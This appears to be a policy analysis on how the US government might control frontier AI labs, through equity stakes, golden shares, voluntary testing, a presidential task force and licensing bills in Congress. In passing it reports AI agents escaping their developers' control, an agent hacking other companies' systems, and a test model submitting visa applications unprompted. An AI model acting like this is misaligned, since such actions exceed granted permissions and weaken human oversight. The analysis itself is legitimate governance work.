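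The limits would be stricter for a successful lab than Reason suggests. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars in its public offering, so officials could not honestly report that it lacked private investors. A lab that had lost its investors could qualify, but the fund can carry over only $2 billion between years, which would not buy much of the lab unless Congress provided more. The bill's larger gap is that it covers only the Defense Production Act. It would not have stopped the Intel purchase, which used CHIPS Act money, and it would probably not cover shares that a lab donated.

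The Senate's version of the 2027 defense authorization bill would add an oversight board, required briefings and guardrails for direct equity investments, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). These provisions concern the Defense Department, so they also would not affect most of the Commerce Department's stakes. Neither bill had become law by early December.

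### Proposals for AI labs

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and it could distribute its returns to American households. White House officials had reportedly been talking with Sam Altman for over a year about a plan for OpenAI to donate shares.

Trump confirmed on June 5 that the government might take part in something similar. He said that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He gave no percentage and did not say whether the shares would carry voting rights.

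Sanders has introduced a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, that would make some AI companies hand over half of their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. The government would get voting rights and board representation, and the fund would pay the public directly as it grew. Trump said of the economics that their positions "aren't that far apart", but the bill would make the transfer compulsory, whereas OpenAI wants to choose what it gives.

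Anthropic has been more cautious, stopping well short of offering the government shares in the company. It has published policy ideas for sharing the gains from AI, and in October 2025 it listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI as one option to study if the economy changed very quickly.

OpenAI's reported offer of 5% in July had not led to any announced agreement by early December. The Congressional Research Service noted in August that the White House had released no details. Congress would probably have to approve any payments to households.

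### The case for a public share

Supporters of government stakes in AI labs want the public to benefit if AI produces enormous profits while replacing many workers. The Intel investment shows that such stakes can make money. Intel's share price later rose, and taxpayers would have had no part in that gain if the government had simply given the company the money. The Council on Foreign Relations article criticizes the administration's deals but defends stakes in industries that national defense needs and private investors neglect, such as rare-earth magnets. That argument does not apply to the leading labs, which have plenty of investors.

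A small stake would not pay households much. The 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion in July, or about $320 for each of roughly 133 million American households. If a fund paid out 4% a year, each household would get about $13. The Washington Examiner estimated that half of the seven largest AI companies would be worth $2.5 trillion, which would provide each household about $750 a year at the same rate. The payments could become much larger if the companies' values kept rising, but a fund would have to sell shares to make them unless the companies paid dividends.

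### Favoritism and a regulator that owns shares

Cato argues that government ownership creates favoritism and conflicts of interest and invites political meddling. Shapiro's advice to Intel is good evidence for this, because if the administration's support can help a chipmaker win customers, competitors without a federal shareholder have reason to worry.

A stake in an AI lab would give the Commerce Department an unusually direct conflict of interest. The department tests new models, controls exports, and in June 2026 forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. If it had owned 5% of OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI's value had risen by 3% as customers looked for a replacement, the department would have gained almost $1.3 billion from its own order. Officials might have acted purely for security reasons, but Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt it. The stake could also make officials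 reluctant to delay a dangerous OpenAI model.

Holding the same percentage of every lab would reduce the first problem but not the second. An independent fund with no contact with regulators would be better still, though the president might be able to replace the people who ran it.

Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes judging a government investment by whether it has defensible legal authority, a clear purpose, an advantage over other tools, and a planned exit. The OpenAI proposal has a reasonably clear purpose but does poorly on the other three criteria. A tax on AI profits could raise money for households from every company without making the government a part-owner of any. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has published a plan for selling the shares.

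### Who votes at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's October 2026 listing documents, ordinary shareholders have very little power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

The trust predates the public listing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust could at first choose one of five directors, rising over time to three, and that its trustees must pursue a stated purpose rather than anyone's profit. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the founders added their special share because each owns only a modest part of the company, so their ordinary votes would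 have counted for little after a listing. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment can change it.

### A tenth of the shares, or one special share

Suppose that Tallis, the hypothetical lab from earlier, has the same structure, and the government acquires 10% of its ordinary shares. At Anthropic's higher November valuation, that would cost $175 billion. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, so the government would have 4.99% of the vote.

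The government would lose any vote that the founders opposed, even if every other ordinary shareholder voted with it. Even if it held half of the ordinary shares, it would have only 24.95% of the votes. If it had promised to vote with the board, as it did at Intel, its 4.99% would normally support management.

Suppose the government instead holds one golden share that covers model releases and transfers of weights abroad but entitles it to no profits.

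| Decision at Tallis | 10% passive stake | Golden share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing most of the directors | No power | No power |
| Merging with another lab | 4.99% of the votes, promised to the board | A veto only if the terms mention mergers |
| Releasing the second model | No power | Veto |
| Sending weights abroad | No power | Veto |
| Changing what the third model learns | No power | No direct power |
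| Receiving a dividend | 10% of the payout | Nothing |

The golden share would give the government far more control for almost no money, but only through a veto, so the government could not order Tallis to build a military model or join a government project. It could use the veto to keep Tallis's second model off the market for as long as the terms allowed, and then bargain over how Tallis trained the third, as Commerce did with Anthropic in June.

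The government's ordinary 10% stake could become more useful later if the founders left and their special share lost its votes. The stake would then carry about 10% of the votes on most matters, though the trust would still choose most of the board. Congress could also override the whole structure. Sanders's bill would attach voting and board rights to the public's half, whereas a donation on OpenAI's terms would carry only the rights OpenAI chose to give.

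## Whether the White House or Congress will create a standing power over AI models

Congress could give a regulator the same power to veto a lab's releases that a golden share would give the government. That would be a standing power, which officials could use against any lab at any time under published rules. In early December 2026, the United States had no law creating such a power. The administration had testing agreements, an executive order and a new task force, all of which relied on the labs' cooperation. Members of Congress had drafted several bills that would legally require the labs to cooperate.

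### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and three more companies signed agreements in May 2026.

CAISI's staff look for dangerous abilities in unreleased models, such as hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and tell the lab what they find, but the lab decides what to fix.

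CAISI has no statutory basis. A commerce secretary could close it, and a lab could stop sharing its models without breaking any law. But a lab might hesitate to leave, because the Commerce Department can put export controls on its models, as it did to Anthropic in June. The sharing agreements are therefore probably harder to leave than their written terms imply, but only because of this implicit threat.

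### What the June order requires

Most of the firm commands in Executive Order 14409 concern the government's own computers. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' networks, and the Defense Department 30 days to strengthen its own defenses. Several agencies then had until August 1, a 60-day deadline, to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for the labs. The framework, which is unpublished, emerged from the White House meeting on August 4.

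Under the order, a lab may ask officials whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If the lab then shares the model, the government must protect the lab's trade secrets. The order sets no penalty for a lab that neither asks nor shares. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses this point and contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make labs report their test results.

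The June order names four statutes, and none of them gives officials power over a developer's models. One defines national security systems. The others are criminal laws against identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, which the attorney general must prioritize enforcing against people who use AI to break into computers. A prosecutor might try to use the hacking law against a lab whose own AI agents broke into another company's systems, but that law mostly covers intentional unauthorized access, and the lab would say it did not intend any.

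### The Super Intelligence Force

Pressure for firmer measures grew during the summer of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest push for safety rules to a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

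The White House responded on September 29 with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that six companies signed. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking. Each also promised to accept outside assessments and to have a board committee review its progress. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

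Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. He has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the defense under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others.

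The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of hacks and other problems. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders warned labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

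On December 3, the Force and the companies set dates for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). With the end of the Force's own 120 days, the calendar is:

- **December 31, 2026:** Each company sets up an internal safety team and hires outside auditors.
- **January 31, 2027:** Each company adopts standards for its internal controls and creates an independent committee to review how well it is keeping the accord.
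- **February 12, 2027:** The Force's 120 days run out.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors are supposed to check. They also haven't fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026).

The Force has no legal powers of its own, but its leaders do. Ferguson's commission, the FTC, can sue companies that deceive their customers. If Tallis, the hypothetical lab from earlier, signed the accord and advertised that outside auditors checked its models, but never hired any, the FTC could call that deception. That would give a "morally binding" promise some legal force, but only for labs that joined the accord.

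### Four proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their plans for managing severe risks, according to ArcaMax. It would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and create a voluntary federal testing program, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

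Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and several colleagues from both parties introduced the part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as placing the most duties on the largest developers, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

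Two stronger proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act and is the table's main source on all three.

| | Great American AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, with about $100 million a year | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, through CAISI |
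| Can it block a release? | No known power; federal testing is voluntary | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Yes; every advanced model needs approval first | Yes; models must also meet government standards |
| Does it place officials inside companies? | No known provision | No; independent organizations check the models | No; independent organizations check the models | Yes |
| Can it limit the pace of development? | No | No | No | Yes |
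| Does it override state laws? | Yes, for three years, on model development | Not stronger ones | Not stronger ones | Not stronger ones |
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft; one part became the original FRONTIER Act | Revised text, without a Republican sponsor | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |

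Congress also has narrower bills. In July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced one that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing another shutdown bill, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

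### How the bills would affect one lab

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organization would check Tallis's second model, which is ready for release, and Tallis could release it unless the regulator intervened. With no binding federal standards, Tallis would struggle to predict when the regulator might intervene. The regulator might also struggle to defend a block in court, because it could not point to a rule that Tallis had broken.

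Under the MONITOR Act, Tallis would have to wait for approval. That would give officials more power than a right to object, because an agency could keep the model off the market by doing nothing.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators working at Tallis would test the second model before its own staff could use it. This would close a gap, because none of the powers officials used in 2026 worked well against a lab that kept its best model for internal research. The bill would also affect the third model during training. CAISI could limit how fast Tallis's models gained abilities, or how much computing power and other inputs went into them, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban AI research that runs without people.

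This is the only proposal in the table that would let officials limit training. They could use the limits to restrict Tallis, but not to assign its researchers to a military model or take ownership of its weights.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the bill became law in July 2027, the evaluators would arrive around January 2029, when the next president takes office. At the current pace of progress, Tallis's third model would be obsolete by then.

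### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. The plan proposes that Congress turn the requirements shared by the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws into national rules, and then override state laws that cover the same risks. Developers would publish safety plans, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and pay for a yearly audit.

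Congress would also make CAISI permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*, Khan (2026) examined the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She writes that under these rules "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". A developer that disagreed with CAISI would have to publish the findings and its response, and might face lawsuits if the model later caused severe harm. Those consequences could discipline a company over ordinary failures, but they would not reverse the harm from something like an epidemic.

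The deadline would weaken testing most when CAISI was busiest. Suppose the law allowed 30 days per model and CAISI could test two models in that time. If five labs submitted models on the same day, three could go on sale untested. Under the MONITOR Act, those three would have to wait. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which would give CAISI more time without letting it delay a model forever.

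CAISI would probably have more trouble getting enough people than enough computers. Khan notes that the Great American AI Act implies a budget of about $100 million a year. Running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap, but the people who can design good tests are expensive. A few hires at the pay Meta offers leading researchers would use up the whole budget.

Khan also objects to the order in which OpenAI's plan would take effect. Congress could override state laws on the day it passed the bill, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, or a ready supply of qualified auditors. If the state laws disappeared first, developers might have several years with few enforceable rules. Such work can take years. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and four years later officials still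 had not settled which incidents companies must report.

She questions whether the plan needs private assessors at all. Outside assessors make sense when there are too many companies for the government to inspect, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government staff could test their models sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they judge. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach.

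OpenAI's plan has one advantage, which Khan acknowledges. If CAISI could not block a model, no single official could keep it from the public because of its answers about politics. Adam Thierer's worry about speech applies much more to the MONITOR Act than to OpenAI's plan. But the plan would also benefit OpenAI commercially, since the company would get one national rulebook and keep the final decision on its own releases.

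In June, Anthropic instead proposed a system like federal aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is possible because a statute can restrict officials as well as empower them, and current law lets the Commerce Department improvise, as it did with Fable 5.

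### Whether licensing would replace a takeover or prepare for one

If officials could stop dangerous releases through licensing, they would have less reason to take over a lab. Their most urgent aim in 2026 was to keep powerful hacking tools away from the wrong users, and a licensing law could do that for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to buy Anthropic. The United States already regulates drug companies and nuclear power plants this way without taking them over. New medicines have needed federal approval for decades, and federal inspectors have worked full-time at nuclear plants since the late 1970s.

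A licensing law could also make a seizure harder to defend under Justice Jackson's test from the steel case. If Congress let officials block Tallis's models under certain conditions but gave them no power to seize the company, Tallis could argue that a seizure went against the will of Congress.

But licensing could also be the first stage of a takeover. The Cairo Review predicts that government control will begin with collecting information about the labs and move on to conditional permission, and these bills fit that sequence fairly well. After two years inside Tallis, evaluators would know how it trains its models, where its computers are and which researchers it cannot replace. If CAISI ran its tests on its own classified machines, it might also hold a working copy of Tallis's weights, though the law could forbid using them for anything except testing.

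Banking shows how inspection can help with a takeover. Federal examiners work inside the largest banks and review the books of smaller ones. When depositors rushed to withdraw money from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, regulators closed it the next day and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. FDIC staff could act that quickly partly because of their long experience with banks. But the bank was failing, and Congress had given the FDIC explicit power to run failed banks. No bill in the table would give CAISI a similar power over AI labs.

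Licensing would therefore probably work more as a substitute for government control than as a first stage of it. CAISI would also hire people who can test models, whereas a government-run lab would need people who can train them. A disaster could change this, because if Congress then rushed through a seizure law, officials already working inside the labs could carry it out much faster than newcomers.

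The SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of development is the most likely exception. In June, Lutnick used control over sales to get promises from Anthropic about future models. An official who could also slow the training of those models would have more leverage, and could use it to make demands unrelated to safety. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring CAISI to give written reasons and letting labs appeal quickly to a court.

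### What the administration has said

Trump's public position shifted several times in the autumn of 2026. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he hosted the labs' chief executives and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, but Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

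In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Two weeks later, his task force set deadlines for the labs to hire auditors.

These statements are less contradictory than they sound. Trump has come to accept that AI carries risks and that labs should make promises about them, but he has not supported a law that would let a regulator block a model's release. He wants Congress to pass some AI legislation, and in March he released a framework covering subjects including children, creators, free speech and the workforce, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

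The administration also has less need for a licensing law than Congress might expect. In June, it restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models without one. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the current approach. But formal rules would also bind the administration. The Commerce Department would have to apply published criteria and defend its decisions in court, whereas a phone call may now be enough to restrict a model. The labs might gain more from such rules than the president would, which may be one reason the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

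### The chance of a new law

Any of these bills that the current Congress has not passed will expire when it ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the stronger bills, since most of their sponsors are Democrats. The change will also remove an obstacle in House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, who had said the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" and called a consensus "elusive".

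A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Many Republicans would have to defy the president on AI, and the three stronger bills had one Republican sponsor in total.

The sponsors have also given up their best bargaining chip by leaving stronger state AI laws in place in the three newer bills, as many safety groups wanted. The White House spent months trying to override state AI laws, and OpenAI wants the same thing, so a deal in which Congress overrode them in return for federal safety rules might have appealed to both. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding federal standards that would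 let states go further. These groups had good reasons, but their position leaves Trump with little to gain from signing.

A law that lets the government block model releases is therefore unlikely while Trump holds his current view, with perhaps a 10% chance of passing by the end of 2027. A narrower law that requires audits, incident reports or an off switch that works might have a 25% chance, because Republicans have sponsored each of those ideas and Congress could attach the law to the annual defense bill. Both chances would rise sharply after a disaster that voters blamed on AI, because Congress would already have several bills to choose from.
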